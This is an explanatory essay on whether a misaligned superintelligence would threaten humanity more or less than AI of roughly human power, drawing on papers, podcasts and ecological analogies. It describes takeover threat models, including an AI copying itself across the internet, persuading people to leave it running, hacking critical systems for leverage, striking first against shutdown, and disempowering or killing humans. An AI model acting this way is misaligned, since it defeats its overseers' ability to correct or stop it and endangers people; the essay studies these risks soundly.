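# Is superintelligence an existential threat, or is the danger confined to AI of roughly human power?

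## What do the two sides disagree about?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all areas of thought that matter. Nobody has built one. People who think one might be built disagree about how dangerous it would be. One side says that a superintelligence would take as little interest in humans as humans take in ants, so AI could threaten our existence only while its power is close to our own. The other side accepts the comparison but thinks it is a reason for fear, because people often destroy anthills, usually without any hostility toward ants.

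*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking on the danger of superintelligence. If you are in charge of a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the valley you plan to flood, Hawking said, "too bad for the ants". Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

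The hopeful side can answer the comparison of humans to ants by pointing out that ants are doing fine. Most colonies are never bulldozed, and nobody is trying to rid the planet of ants. Some people on this side prefer to compare humans to bacteria, because they expect the gap between a superintelligence and a person to be much wider than the gap between a person and an insect, and they doubt that a mind so far above ours would want the things we live on. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) attributes a related argument to Barnett, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

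The hopeful claim, which we call the comparable-power argument, is that AI threatens humanity's existence only while its power is comparable to ours. The opposing claim, the wide-gap argument, is that the danger grows as the gap between AI's power and ours widens.

### Misalignment, rivalry and takeoff

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), explains one of its main claims, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is logically possible for a mind as able as Einstein's to have the sole aim of counting the blades of grass in a yard. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, in ways that matter to people. Such an AI need not bear any ill will, and Rendall and colleagues add that it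 need not be conscious. Mohseni treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, without making any claim about its inner life.

Both sides take misalignment for granted. An AI that fully shared humanity's goals would be no threat to humanity at any level of power. (An obedient superintelligence in the hands of one government might well threaten everybody else, but then the danger comes from the people who hold it, and that is a different argument.)

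Rivalry is conflict between parties who want the same scarce things, or who can each endanger the other. Two states that claim the same river are rivals. Hawking's engineer and the ants are not, since the ants cannot hurt the engineer and the engineer has no use for an anthill. Discussions of AI risk often fail to separate rivalry from other kinds of harm. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, sorted what speakers said into chains of reasoning. The chain in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity appeared 14 times, from 12 speakers. It ends with an AI that "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity", and only "competes" plainly describes rivalry. The comparable-power argument is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would compete with us, but it is much less clear that it is a reason to doubt that we would be in the way.

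Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, which may take days or decades. Brundage reports that Bostrom could not rule out a slow takeoff but thought a moderate or fast one deserved serious attention.

### Extinction and disempowerment

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as "a family of endpoints". These include extinction, in which everyone dies, and disempowerment, in which humanity suffers a lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people die.

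Disempowerment can lead to extinction. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minority of people accept two AI systems as their government and the rest refuse. A global war follows and kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live under the control of the AI systems, which privately build a fleet of robots and an economy that can run without human labour. The systems then begin to harvest living things, including people, for building material and fuel. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how likely these events are, but it illustrates how disempowerment and extinction can have different causes. The survivors lose their freedom because of the war, and they die later, when the AI systems' economy no longer depends on them.

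Disempowerment might also last indefinitely with nobody dying of it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) grants that a superintelligence is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, and still concludes that it would take some but not all of what people make. People who expected to lose everything could threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would leave little worth taking. Humanity would survive in such a world as a taxpayer without a vote. (The reasoning requires that people still make something the AI wants.)

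If a superintelligence treated us as we treat ants, most of us might survive, but we would have lost control of our future, just as ants have no say in where people build dams. So even if the comparable-power argument succeeds, it would show only that we would avoid extinction, and we could still be disempowered. Whether that would count as an existential catastrophe depends on how much the superintelligence left us. If it left us only Earth, someone who hoped our descendants would settle other worlds would say we had lost most of our prospects, though someone who never expected us to leave might not feel the loss.

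### Intelligence, capability and power

Arguments about superintelligence tend to treat intelligence as if it were power, but it is possible to have a lot of one and little of the other. Intelligence is a general ability to work out how to reach one's goals. Capability is what a system can do, given a task and the means to carry it out. Power is the ability to change the world to suit one's ends, and it depends on factories, money, weapons and allies as well as intelligence. A head of government of ordinary intelligence has far more power than a brilliant prisoner.

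Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded thinking about advanced AI. They prefer to talk about capability and power, and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is very advanced. Rendall and colleagues are far less confident that anyone could keep a highly capable AI from gaining power. They suggest that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. If they are right, a capable AI could gain power fairly easily. It would still need to use chips, power stations and bank accounts that people now own, and much depends on how long that would take.

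Mohseni's mathematical model of bargaining between humans and AI separates an AI's capability from its independence and from the losses each side would suffer if bargaining failed. Capability is how much the AI achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources. Independence, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the fraction of its productivity the AI would keep if humans no longer received the resources that sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If the other quantities stay fixed, raising capability doesn't affect whether exchange alone can leave both sides better off. Mohseni expects independence to grow with capability in practice, but a very clever system that needs human crews to keep its electricity on could be in a weaker position than a less clever one with its own robots.

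The phrase "as capable as humans" is also ambiguous, because "humans" may mean one person, an institution or the whole of humanity. Rendall and colleagues describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. This description compares AI with individuals, who are not very powerful. Even the most gifted person could not design and build an airliner alone, but large companies do so routinely.

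A company cannot duplicate its best engineer, though, whereas an AI's operator can run as many copies of it as the hardware allows. Rendall and colleagues note that AIs could come to outnumber us this way. According to the reference entry *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom used that term for a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. By that definition, a large enough group of AIs could be a superintelligence even if none of them was cleverer than a good engineer, provided they worked together well.

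Comparable power is a state in which neither AI nor humanity could be confident of defeating the other without heavy losses. The comparison is with humanity as a whole, including its armies and power grids, so a single AI with one person's talents falls far short. Even an AI that surpassed every human at every intellectual task might lack comparable power for a while, because people would still control the machinery that kept it running. AI of roughly human ability and AI of comparable power may therefore arrive years apart.

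### Where each side places the danger

The table divides the future into three stages by how powerful AI is, and shows how much existential danger each argument implies at each stage. It includes a third position, the bargaining view, according to which a rough balance of power between humans and AI is safest because each side then has reason to reach an agreement.

| Stage | Comparable-power argument | Wide-gap argument | Bargaining view |
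|---|---|---|---|
| AI much weaker than humanity | Low: people can correct it or switch it off | Low for the moment, though people are already building what comes next | Low: the AI has little to threaten anyone with |
| Comparable power | Highest: both sides want the same things and can hurt each other | Serious, and perhaps the last chance to stop a misaligned system | Low: each side has something to offer and something to lose |
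| AI much stronger than humanity | Low: the AI has no reason to compete with us | Highest: it can destroy or displace us without any quarrel | High: it neither needs us nor fears us |

An AI much weaker than humanity could not destroy it, so the bargaining view is best read as a claim about the stages at which an AI could do grave harm. The wide-gap argument does not imply that the middle stage is harmless, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists "Superintelligence is required" among the objections to its case.

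The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein hold something close to the bargaining view. As Mohseni describes their work, they argue that AIs with the right to make contracts and hold property could trade repeatedly with humans, to the benefit of both. They exclude the most capable systems, which might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking us. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* claims more broadly that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, avoidance of conflict or indifference. It supports this with examples from nature and some hypothetical cases, and it assumes that humans and AGI would be no exception, which is the first thing a doubter would dispute.

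Other writers expect a rough balance of power to be dangerous. Goldstein himself, in separate work that Mohseni cites, thinks failures of information and commitment are unusually likely between humans and AI. Either side might misjudge the other's strength, or doubt that the other would keep its word. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma before superintelligence, in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects an attempt to shut it down. Both may then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

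Even a peaceful agreement that both sides accept could leave humans worse off than if they had never built a strong AI. Mohseni points out that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. For humans facing a strong AI, that could be less than they had before the AI existed, because without a deal they might lose land, energy and materials that are now theirs.

### What the answer turns on

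Four questions separate these positions, and a person can consistently give any mixture of answers.

- Does a superior AI need what we need? If it runs on sunlight, land and metal, it has a use for things we depend on, whatever it thinks of us. If greater intelligence opens up resources that people cannot reach or do not want, the conflict may lapse. The comparable-power argument needs something like the second answer.
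- Is indifference safe? An AI with no interest in us would not set out to hurt us, and it would not go to any trouble to avoid hurting us. Yudkowsky and Soares address the question "Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" in their book. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* they rest their replies to other hopes on two points: that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Both points, if true, remove reasons to keep us. Whether an AI would also have a reason to remove us, or would do so by accident, needs an argument of its own.
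- Do even matches breed war? Two sides that can each do the other serious damage have a motive to strike first and a motive to make a deal. The comparable-power argument relies on the first motive prevailing and the bargaining view on the second.
- Does takeoff pass through comparable power at all? If the passage to superintelligence takes days, AI might go from manageable to overwhelming with almost nothing in between, and the middle row of the table would describe a stage that hardly exists. If it takes decades, humanity has to get through that stage before anyone learns what a superintelligence would do. The speed is welcome or unwelcome depending on who is right. Someone who puts the danger at comparable power should want that period over quickly. On the bargaining view, haste would throw away the only years in which people had both a reason to bargain and something to bargain with.

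## Why might only AI of roughly human power be a threat?

Even the winner of a war pays for it, so nobody sensible starts one without a prize in view. The comparable-power argument applies this thought to AI. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An AI much weaker than humanity could not defeat it.
2. An AI would fight humanity only over something scarce that it wanted, and only if the prize were worth more than the fight would cost.
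3. An AI of comparable power would want electricity, factories and other things that people depend on, and would have a real chance of taking them.
4. A far superior AI would use other resources, so it would not want ours.
5. A far superior AI would not find people in its way.
6. So AI threatens humanity's existence only while its power is comparable to ours.

The claim about weak AI is nearly true by definition, because an AI that could defeat humanity would not be much weaker than humanity. The claim about prizes is ordinary prudence, but it covers only fights, and the engineer in Hawking's example harms the ants without fighting them. To reach its conclusion, the argument must also rule out such harm, and for that it relies heavily on the claim that we would not be in the AI's way.

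Someone can be in your way as an obstacle, who can stop you from doing something, or as a bystander, who happens to be where you want to do it. Ants cannot stop anyone from building a dam, but their nest is still where the water will go. The more powerful an AI is relative to humanity, the less of an obstacle we become, but we could still be in its way as bystanders. The argument that only AI of roughly human power is a threat therefore needs a reason to think that a superintelligence would pursue its goals elsewhere, and there are several candidates.

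### Other resources

The most direct argument is that each large step up in power may open resources that weaker beings could not use. Ants need organic matter. People need food too, but they run their civilisation on fossil fuels, nuclear power and sunlight, and a solar panel on a roof takes almost nothing that ants need. An AI of about our own ability would need electricity from power stations that people built, so it might compete with us for it. A superintelligence would have found a better source of energy. It would be odd for it to pull down our houses for their bricks, since leaving them alone takes no energy.

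The better resources available to a superintelligence might include heat from deep inside the Earth, a Dyson sphere (a vast shell of solar collectors around the Sun), black holes, or undiscovered physics. But stronger beings have so far used more energy than weaker ones and done more damage in getting it. An oil field alters a landscape more than a woodcutter does, and an energy source beyond anything we know might have even worse side effects. Our only examples of beings vastly more powerful than us that need nothing we have are gods in stories, and a superintelligence like that would resemble them more than it would any machine.

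The history of human energy use also fits the argument less well than it first appears. People kept using older resources after they learned to use new ones. They still cut down forests after they had coal, and through farming they now take far more organic matter from the land than any ant colony could. If a superintelligence behaved the same way, it would use our sources of energy as well as new ones.

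A defender of the comparable-power argument might reply that whether an AI wants what we want depends on how much it resembles a living thing, and has little to do with its intelligence. That may be true, and it is some comfort to anyone who expects AI to be very unlike an animal. But it gives up the comparable-power argument, because a superintelligence would then be no less likely than a human-level AI to want our electricity, and much better able to take it. The defender might say instead that a superintelligence is by definition unpredictable, so we should not assume that we know all the energy sources it would find. We should not assume that, but if it is unpredictable, we also cannot count on it to leave our supplies alone.

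The same reasoning also gives some hope about AI of roughly human ability. Such an AI might find people useful, since our eyes and ears are the product of millions of years of evolution and would be hard to replace. It might also negotiate over electricity, because each side could still hurt the other. Anyone who accepts these points is close to accepting the bargaining view, and needs some other reason to think the danger peaks when AI and humans are comparably powerful.

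### Other habitats

Another version of the argument is that people and computers do well in different places. People need air, fresh water, mild temperatures and farmland. Computers need none of these for their own sake, and moisture and oxygen corrode them. Given a free choice, a civilisation of machines might settle in a desert, on the Moon or in open space, where no night or cloud interrupts the sunlight. (Space also has drawbacks for machines, such as that they can get rid of heat in a vacuum only by radiating it.) Because they would prefer different places, people and machines would have little reason to fight.

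However, AI starts on Earth, not in its ideal habitat. It runs in buildings, many of them cooled with fresh water, and uses electricity from the grids that serve houses and hospitals. Moving to the Moon would take mines, factories and launch sites, which would first have to be built on Earth. The comparison of habitats is therefore most convincing for an AI that has already left.

This version has an exception. If people try to control an AI, by switching it off or forcing it to work for them, they give it a reason to act against them even if it has no use for anything they own. The exception is a large one, because developers try to control every AI they build. It also suggests a better explanation of why AI of comparable power would be dangerous than competition for electricity does. An AI has most reason to resist control while people might succeed in controlling it. Once it is far more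 powerful than us, it can disregard our efforts because they can't affect it.

This argument has two problems. First, even people too weak to switch off a superintelligence might be able to build a second one that could challenge it, so it would still have a reason to keep us away from advanced computers. It could do that without killing anybody, but if a machine forbids us to develop our own technology, we have lost control of our future. Second, the exception seems to imply that we should stop trying to control AI. That would be good advice only if an AI left to itself would leave us alone, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

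### Resources in space

TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a speech at the AI for Good Global Summit by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, then scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. He had no doubt that AI comparable to human intelligence would arrive within the next few decades, and superhuman AI "very soon after that". He expected AIs to realise that most resources lie beyond the Earth's biosphere, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. They would set their own goals and expand into space where humans could not follow, travelling by radio at the speed of light and covering the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

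Schmidhuber is surely right that most resources are beyond Earth, but their location also affects how soon anyone uses them. Most of the world's fresh water is ice, yet people draw theirs from nearby rivers. For an AI that starts on Earth, the nearest metal, energy and factories are the ones we use. Even travel by radio requires a receiver at the far end, which something has to build and deliver. An AI with the whole galaxy ahead of it might lose very little by sparing the Earth, and that is a serious consideration in our favour. But the abundance of resources elsewhere doesn't settle whether the AI would bother to spare us.

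The speech is also little reassurance to anyone who cares about more than survival. Schmidhuber told his audience that humans would not "stay the crown of creation", but that they could still feel beauty in being part of a grander process. He was consoling them for the loss of our place in the world, which he expected. If he is also right that superhuman AI will follow human-level AI very soon, the period of danger under the comparable-power argument would be brief.

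### Cooperation, avoidance or indifference

According to Kiel Brennan-Marquez, writing on AI risk assumes throughout that a powerful misaligned AGI would probably use its power against people. Brennan-Marquez disputes this assumption in *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay that the funding website Manifund lists under the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest. The essay cites Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) as one example. The report makes a six-premise case that AI will lead to existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith thinks that agents much more intelligent than us would plausibly have reasons to seek power over us if their objectives were faulty.

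Brennan-Marquez instead expects cooperation, avoidance of conflict or indifference. These three outcomes depend on the gap in power between AI and humans in quite different ways.

Cooperation happens when each side has something the other can use. An AGI might look after people because they are useful to it, as we look after bees, or keep them in case they become useful later. Brennan-Marquez accepts that this could amount to "farming" us, and suggests that a domesticated humanity might flourish more than we have on our own. That may be true, but we would still be disempowered. Our usefulness is also likely to shrink as AI improves, unless we can do something a superintelligence would find hard to replace.

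An AI might avoid conflict because fighting would damage it. Trying to destroy an opponent tends to do the attacker more damage the longer it goes on, because the survivors retaliate and sabotage. A strong party that foresees this will often look for a new supply of whatever it wants, or take a share and leave the rest. An AGI short of energy might devise a better way to collect it, or let people go on using the existing power stations to keep them quiet. This reasoning is sensible, but it works best when the weaker side can still do real damage. A far superior AI would have much less retaliation to fear. By this reasoning, an AI would show restraint when its power is comparable to ours and less restraint as the gap widens, which is the reverse of the comparable-power argument.

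That leaves indifference, which does become more likely as the gap grows. Brennan-Marquez finds plankton the most plausible model for our relations with AGI, because people almost never think about plankton. Our fate would then depend entirely on the AGI's goals. If it devoted itself to making its own kind of art, or to mastering the board game Go, we might not even notice. If it wanted to make the Earth a perfect sphere for an astrophysics experiment, human civilisation might be finished. Brennan-Marquez also grants that our indifference has been very bad for many rainforest plants and animals. Indifference is therefore the essay's strongest support for the comparable-power argument, but also its largest concession to the view that superintelligence is a threat.

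### Does greater capability make attack less likely?

Brennan-Marquez argues that a more capable AI would be better at avoiding threats as well as eliminating them, and that its choice would depend on which took less effort. This challenges the common worry that an AI able to destroy humanity would be more likely to do it simply because it could. Similarly, if we had a weapon that could kill whole schools of jellyfish at once, we might still not exterminate them, provided it were less trouble for each diver to deal with the few that came near.

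This is a good answer to anyone who argues that an AI would eliminate people because it could. It does not show that a more capable AI would choose avoidance, though, because both options can become easier and either one could end up the easier of the two. Suppose eliminating people would take an AI 100 units of effort and working around them would take 20, so it works around them. Now suppose the AI becomes far more capable. If both figures fall to a tenth, they become 10 and 2, and the AI still works around people. If elimination falls to 1 and avoidance only to 5, elimination now takes less effort. If elimination falls to 50 and avoidance to 1, avoidance takes a fiftieth as much effort as elimination, down from a fifth.

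If the two costs really did fall in proportion, that would count against the comparable-power argument. Whichever option had the lower cost at comparable power would still have the lower cost however strong the AI became. An AI with good reason to fight us when it was our equal would still have that reason as a superintelligence, and would be far better able to act on it.

For the danger to fall as the gap widens, the costs and gains have to change unevenly in a particular way. Let *F* be what a fight would cost the AI, *V* the value to it of what people occupy and use, and *D* the damage it expects people to do if it leaves them alone. Fighting pays when

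*V* + *D* > *F*.

When an AI and people have comparable power, people could switch the AI off or wreck its equipment. The danger they pose to it (*D*) is therefore large, and so is the harm it would suffer in a fight (*F*), for much the same reason. Suppose *D* is 90, *F* is 100, and what people occupy is worth 30 to the AI (*V*). The AI has a reason to attack, because *V* and *D* together exceed *F*, and most of that reason is the danger people pose. As the AI pulls ahead, people lose the ability to hurt it, so *D* and *F* both fall towards zero. If *D* drops to 0 and *F* to 2, the decision depends on *V*. The AI gains by attacking if *V* is still 30, but should leave people alone if *V* is 1.

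The numbers are invented, but they show what has to happen for the comparable-power argument to work. It is not enough that a superintelligence has nothing to fear from us. What we have must also become nearly worthless to it, so nearly worthless that it isn't worth even a very cheap fight. Growth in power gives no direct reason to expect that, since land and metal do not lose their uses when their would-be owner gets stronger. The claim that a far superior AI would use other resources has to supply the reason. (The sum also leaves out anything the AI might gain from us alive. If people were useful to it, *F* would include the loss of whatever they provided.)

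The comparison between avoiding people and eliminating them leaves out a third option, carrying on regardless. Hawking's engineer builds the dam without trying to exterminate the ants or moving the dam to save them. When the weaker party is no threat, carrying on usually takes the least effort, since taking care requires extra work. Brennan-Marquez treats this case as one of indifference, where the outcome depends on the AI's goals, so the point that an abler AI can avoid conflict more easily does little to make it less worrying.

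### Harm in passing and loss of control

Someone can accept the comparable-power argument without believing that a superintelligence would be harmless. In some versions of the argument, it would still hurt people by accident, and no version gives us a way to keep control of our future.

| Version | Harm in passing | Extinction | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other resources | A defender can allow that a superintelligence would sometimes tread on people | Very unlikely, if it has no use for what we live on | Possible |
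| Other habitats | Unlikely once the machines have moved away | Unlikely, unless people try to control the AI and it fights back | Possible, especially if the AI wants to prevent rivals |
| Resources in space, as TelecomTV reports them | Left open | Left open | Expected, in that people lose first place |
| Three outcomes, from Brennan-Marquez | Accepted, as with rainforest species | Possible but highly unlikely | Possible, in the form of domestication |

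Disempowerment remains a threat in every row because an AI with no use for our land has less reason to kill us but no more reason to do as we ask. We might keep running our own affairs in the places it ignored, but only while it ignored them.

Allowing for harm in passing also weakens the argument more than it may seem to. Ants survive the anthills that people flood because they have colonies nearly everywhere and no single dam covers all of them. Humanity lives on one planet. If a superintelligence's projects were about the size of our dams, its carelessness would kill only some people, but if they affected the whole atmosphere or the sunlight that reaches the Earth, a single accident might kill everyone. So someone who says that a superintelligence would only harm us now and then has to assume that its projects would be small enough to leave most people unaffected.

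### How many sceptics reason this way?

Few people seem to make this argument, at least in public. *Why They Disagree* examined interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and filled in unstated premises that the arguments needed. A third model compared the two results and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, from 364 guest appearances. On existential risk, the models labelled 87 conclusions optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They then grouped the chains of reasoning by mechanism, meaning the cause-and-effect story that led to each conclusion.

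Only one of the 101 optimistic entries in the study's catalogue of mechanisms matches the comparable-power argument almost exactly. That speaker held that a superintelligence would be so different from us in capability that its interests would not conflict with ours, so it would have no reason to fight over human concerns. Three more entries, each from a different speaker, come close. In these, AIs might be fascinated by life at first, then lose interest in people and turn to one another for company.

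Sceptics more often doubted that anyone was close to building a superintelligence (ten chains, ten speakers), or held that the real danger was people misusing AI (eight chains, eight speakers). Some pessimists (six chains, four speakers) saw the intelligence gap itself as the danger, because a vastly more intelligent AI could predict and exploit us, and we could neither control nor negotiate with it.

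The counts are rough because podcast guests are not a random sample, and guests who were never asked about superintelligence had no reason to say that it would ignore us. Two human reviewers checked a later version of the extractions and reported no invented claims, though one found a missing conclusion and a few vague ones. An argument that few guests make may still be correct.

One common kind of optimism is easy to mistake for the comparable-power argument. In six chains, five speakers argue that people seek dominance because they evolved to, and that AI, which people design, need not have that drive. The computer scientist Yann LeCun says something like this in an interview that *Why They Disagree* analyses. He thinks the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species, and that people have no strong incentive to build it into machines but do have incentives to make them submissive.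 If he is right, AI of comparable power would be no more inclined to attack us than a superintelligence would, so his argument, unlike the comparable-power argument, is a reason not to worry much about either.

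## What do encounters between unequal species and societies show?

Both sides have used ants, plankton and jellyfish mainly to illustrate what they already believe. Some encounters between unequal parties can also serve as evidence, because biologists have watched them closely or counted the dead. If the comparable-power argument is right, parties of similar power should do each other the most harm, and harm should decrease as one side becomes much more powerful. If the wide-gap argument is right, harm should increase as the gap widens.

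### Two species in one tube

The classic evidence that similar species cannot share a habitat comes from a laboratory experiment in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), by the Russian biologist Gause. He put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that eats bacteria, into the same small tube, starting with 20 of each. Every day he replaced the liquid and added a fixed amount of bacteria, so the food supply stayed level and waste did not build up. He also removed a tenth of the liquid each day, counted the creatures in it, and destroyed the sample.

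In one version of the experiment, *P. aurelia* living alone grew to a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* to 64. Grown together, they were eating all the available food by the fifth day. From then on, the daily sample removed a tenth of each population. *P. aurelia*, which multiplied faster, made up its loss and took some of the food that *P. caudatum* needed to recover. This happened day after day until *P. caudatum* was gone. Under the general principle that ecologists call competitive exclusion, two species with identical needs cannot live together indefinitely.

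Gause's result supports the idea that needing the same resources as another species is dangerous, but not the idea that being evenly matched is. Neither species attacked the other; *P. caudatum* died out because *P. aurelia* ate its food. According to the mathematical theory Gause was testing, any advantage lets one species displace the other, and a bigger advantage should make this happen sooner. A superintelligence that ran on our electricity would be in the position of *P. aurelia*, but with a much larger advantage.

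Species with different needs can coexist. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows *P. caudatum* surviving alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast. The hopeful side expects the same of a superintelligence with its own sources of energy. But a superintelligence could use any energy source worth the trouble, whereas a *Paramecium* has a more or less fixed diet. Gause also quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who thought that living things compete above all for usable energy from the Sun, since the materials they need are plentiful. If that also holds for machines, an AI on Earth could be utterly unlike us and still share our need for usable energy.

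Two other findings make it hard to draw a simple lesson. Waste from the species of bacteria that Gause had used as food slowed *P. caudatum* down. In later experiments without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than its rival, so which species was superior depended on the surroundings. And in its first days in tubes shared with the species that would replace it, *P. caudatum* grew better than it did alone, apparently because the extra feeding thinned the bacteria to a healthier density. People who benefit from AI today likewise cannot infer much from that about what will happen when resources run short.

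### The Neanderthals

The disappearance of the Neanderthals looks like a similar case on the scale of a continent. They closely resembled us, lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, and vanished about 40,000 years ago, around the time modern humans arrived. The 2019 paper *Living on the edge* describes competition for food as the most commonly accepted explanation, in which modern humans won because they had better tools, greater cognitive ability, a broader diet and wider social networks.

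Specialists seem less convinced than one might expect that Neanderthals died out because modern humans were more intelligent. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 people, nearly all of them academic researchers, to rate possible causes of the extinction from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental causes 3.08, and competition with modern humans only 2.40. Small Neanderthal population size scored 4.44, the highest of any single cause. Superior human cognition scored 2.19, and only differences in body shape scored lower. Fewer than a third of the researchers invited by email replied, and a poll cannot settle what happened 40,000 years ago. Still, anyone who cites the Neanderthals as a clear case of a more intelligent species defeating a less intelligent one goes further than the field does.

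A population can die out without any competitor. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated Neanderthal populations with the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, so the Neanderthals had no built-in inferiority. When people are few and scattered, some struggle to find mates and fewer women give birth each year, which biologists call an Allee effect. A simulated population of 1,000 died out within 10,000 years in all ten runs once this effect was strong enough to cut the share of women giving birth each year from 33% to 25%, or from one birth every three years to one every four. A birth every four years is well within the range for hunter-gatherers today.

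The simulations show that the Neanderthals' small population could have been enough to cause their extinction, but it had been small for more than 300,000 years, so size alone does not explain why they died out when they did. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have contributed without competing for food, by changing where Neanderthals lived and leaving their groups more isolated. If so, the Neanderthals' fate was closer to that of the ants in Hawking's valley than to defeat by a rival. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) offers another possible explanation, that Neanderthals were absorbed through interbreeding with modern humans who immigrated repeatedly in small numbers. This has no obvious counterpart with AI, since people and AI systems cannot interbreed.

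### Killing among chimpanzees

Chimpanzees in neighbouring communities are very similar rivals. They want the same land, food and mates, and one adult male is roughly a match for another. If similarity were the main danger, we might expect chimpanzees to fight most when the two sides were evenly matched.

*Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) combined five decades of records from 18 communities of chimpanzees and 4 of bonobos, a closely related ape. The records included 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers witnessed 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. They included only one suspected killing by bonobos. The study tested whether chimpanzees kill because people have disturbed them, for instance by feeding them or cutting down forest, or because killing gets them more territory, food or mates. Measures of human disturbance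 did not predict the number of killings. Communities with more males, and those living at higher density, had more killings.

In 62 of the 99 chimpanzee killings that researchers witnessed or inferred, the victim came from another community. In the 30 attacks between communities where the researchers knew how many adults and adolescents were on each side, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders eight to one. Wilson and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees kill to eliminate rivals when they can do so at little risk to themselves.

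This fits the condition for a fight in the previous section, *V* + *D* > *F*. The neighbours' land is valuable no matter who occupies it, and *F* is close to zero because a lone chimpanzee can do very little damage to eight others. Rivalry was the motive for attacking, and the imbalance made it possible. Under the comparable-power argument, a large imbalance is a reason for rivalry to end, but it does not end rivalry among chimpanzees.

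The eight-to-one figure describes only encounters in which a chimpanzee died. To know how much an imbalance adds to the danger, we would also need the numbers on each side in encounters that ended without a killing. If most encounters were lopsided anyway, the figure would be weaker evidence that imbalance makes killing more likely. Even with overwhelming strength, attackers did not kill indiscriminately. They sometimes took an infant from its mother and let her live, although they seemed able to kill her too. And because these chimpanzees all needed the same things, the study provides no evidence about what a much stronger party does when it wants nothing that the weaker one has.

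### Animals in the path of human expansion

For that we have to look at our own record with other animals. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collects figures from many sources in order to estimate how often a newly capable species destroys others. About half of all species of megafauna, the very large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out shortly after humans arrived. A count that includes medium-sized mammals puts the loss at 34%. The timing does not prove that people were responsible for all of this, since the climate also changed a good deal over those millennia. And people hunted many of these animals for food, which is hardly indifference. (A superintelligence would presumably not want us for meat.)

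Someone who accepts the comparable-power argument might take encouragement from how humans have treated large animals. A band of hunters with spears was not much stronger than a mammoth, and people with helicopters and rifles now protect elephants. Perhaps we were most dangerous to other animals when we were closest to them in power.

The modern figures do not support this. People now use about half of the world's land. Since 1970, wildlife populations have declined by an average of 69%. This is an average across populations, not the share of wild animals lost, and it reflects hunting and other pressures as well as habitat loss. Freitas-Groff projects from the current status of threatened species that about 16% of all mammal species will be extinct within a century. The wildlife declines happened while people were further ahead of other animals than ever before, and very few of the animals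 threatened us. A farmer who clears a forest to grow soya wants the land, and the frogs that lived there lose it even though the farmer never thought about them.

However, a powerful newcomer is not always a disaster for the residents. On islands where people introduced mammals, each new predator species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points, while each new plant-eating species had no measurable effect. The harm depended on what the newcomer ate, which fits the hopeful side's argument about resources. Humans are a discouraging example because we found uses for nearly everything.

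### How much the estimate depends on the comparison

A reference class is a set of past events that resemble the one being forecast. To estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take, it is usually better to ask how long other people's took than to add up the planned steps. We have no past superintelligences to study, so any reference class for them relies on a loose comparison, and the estimate depends heavily on which class we choose. The table gives some of Freitas-Groff's figures.

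| Comparison | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of humans | Share of megafauna species that died out soon afterwards | 50% |
| Arrival of a great ape species | The same losses, averaged over 8 species | 6.25% |
| Arrival of a primate species | The same losses, averaged over 450 species | 0.11% |
| Threats such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction in 50 years | 0.005% |
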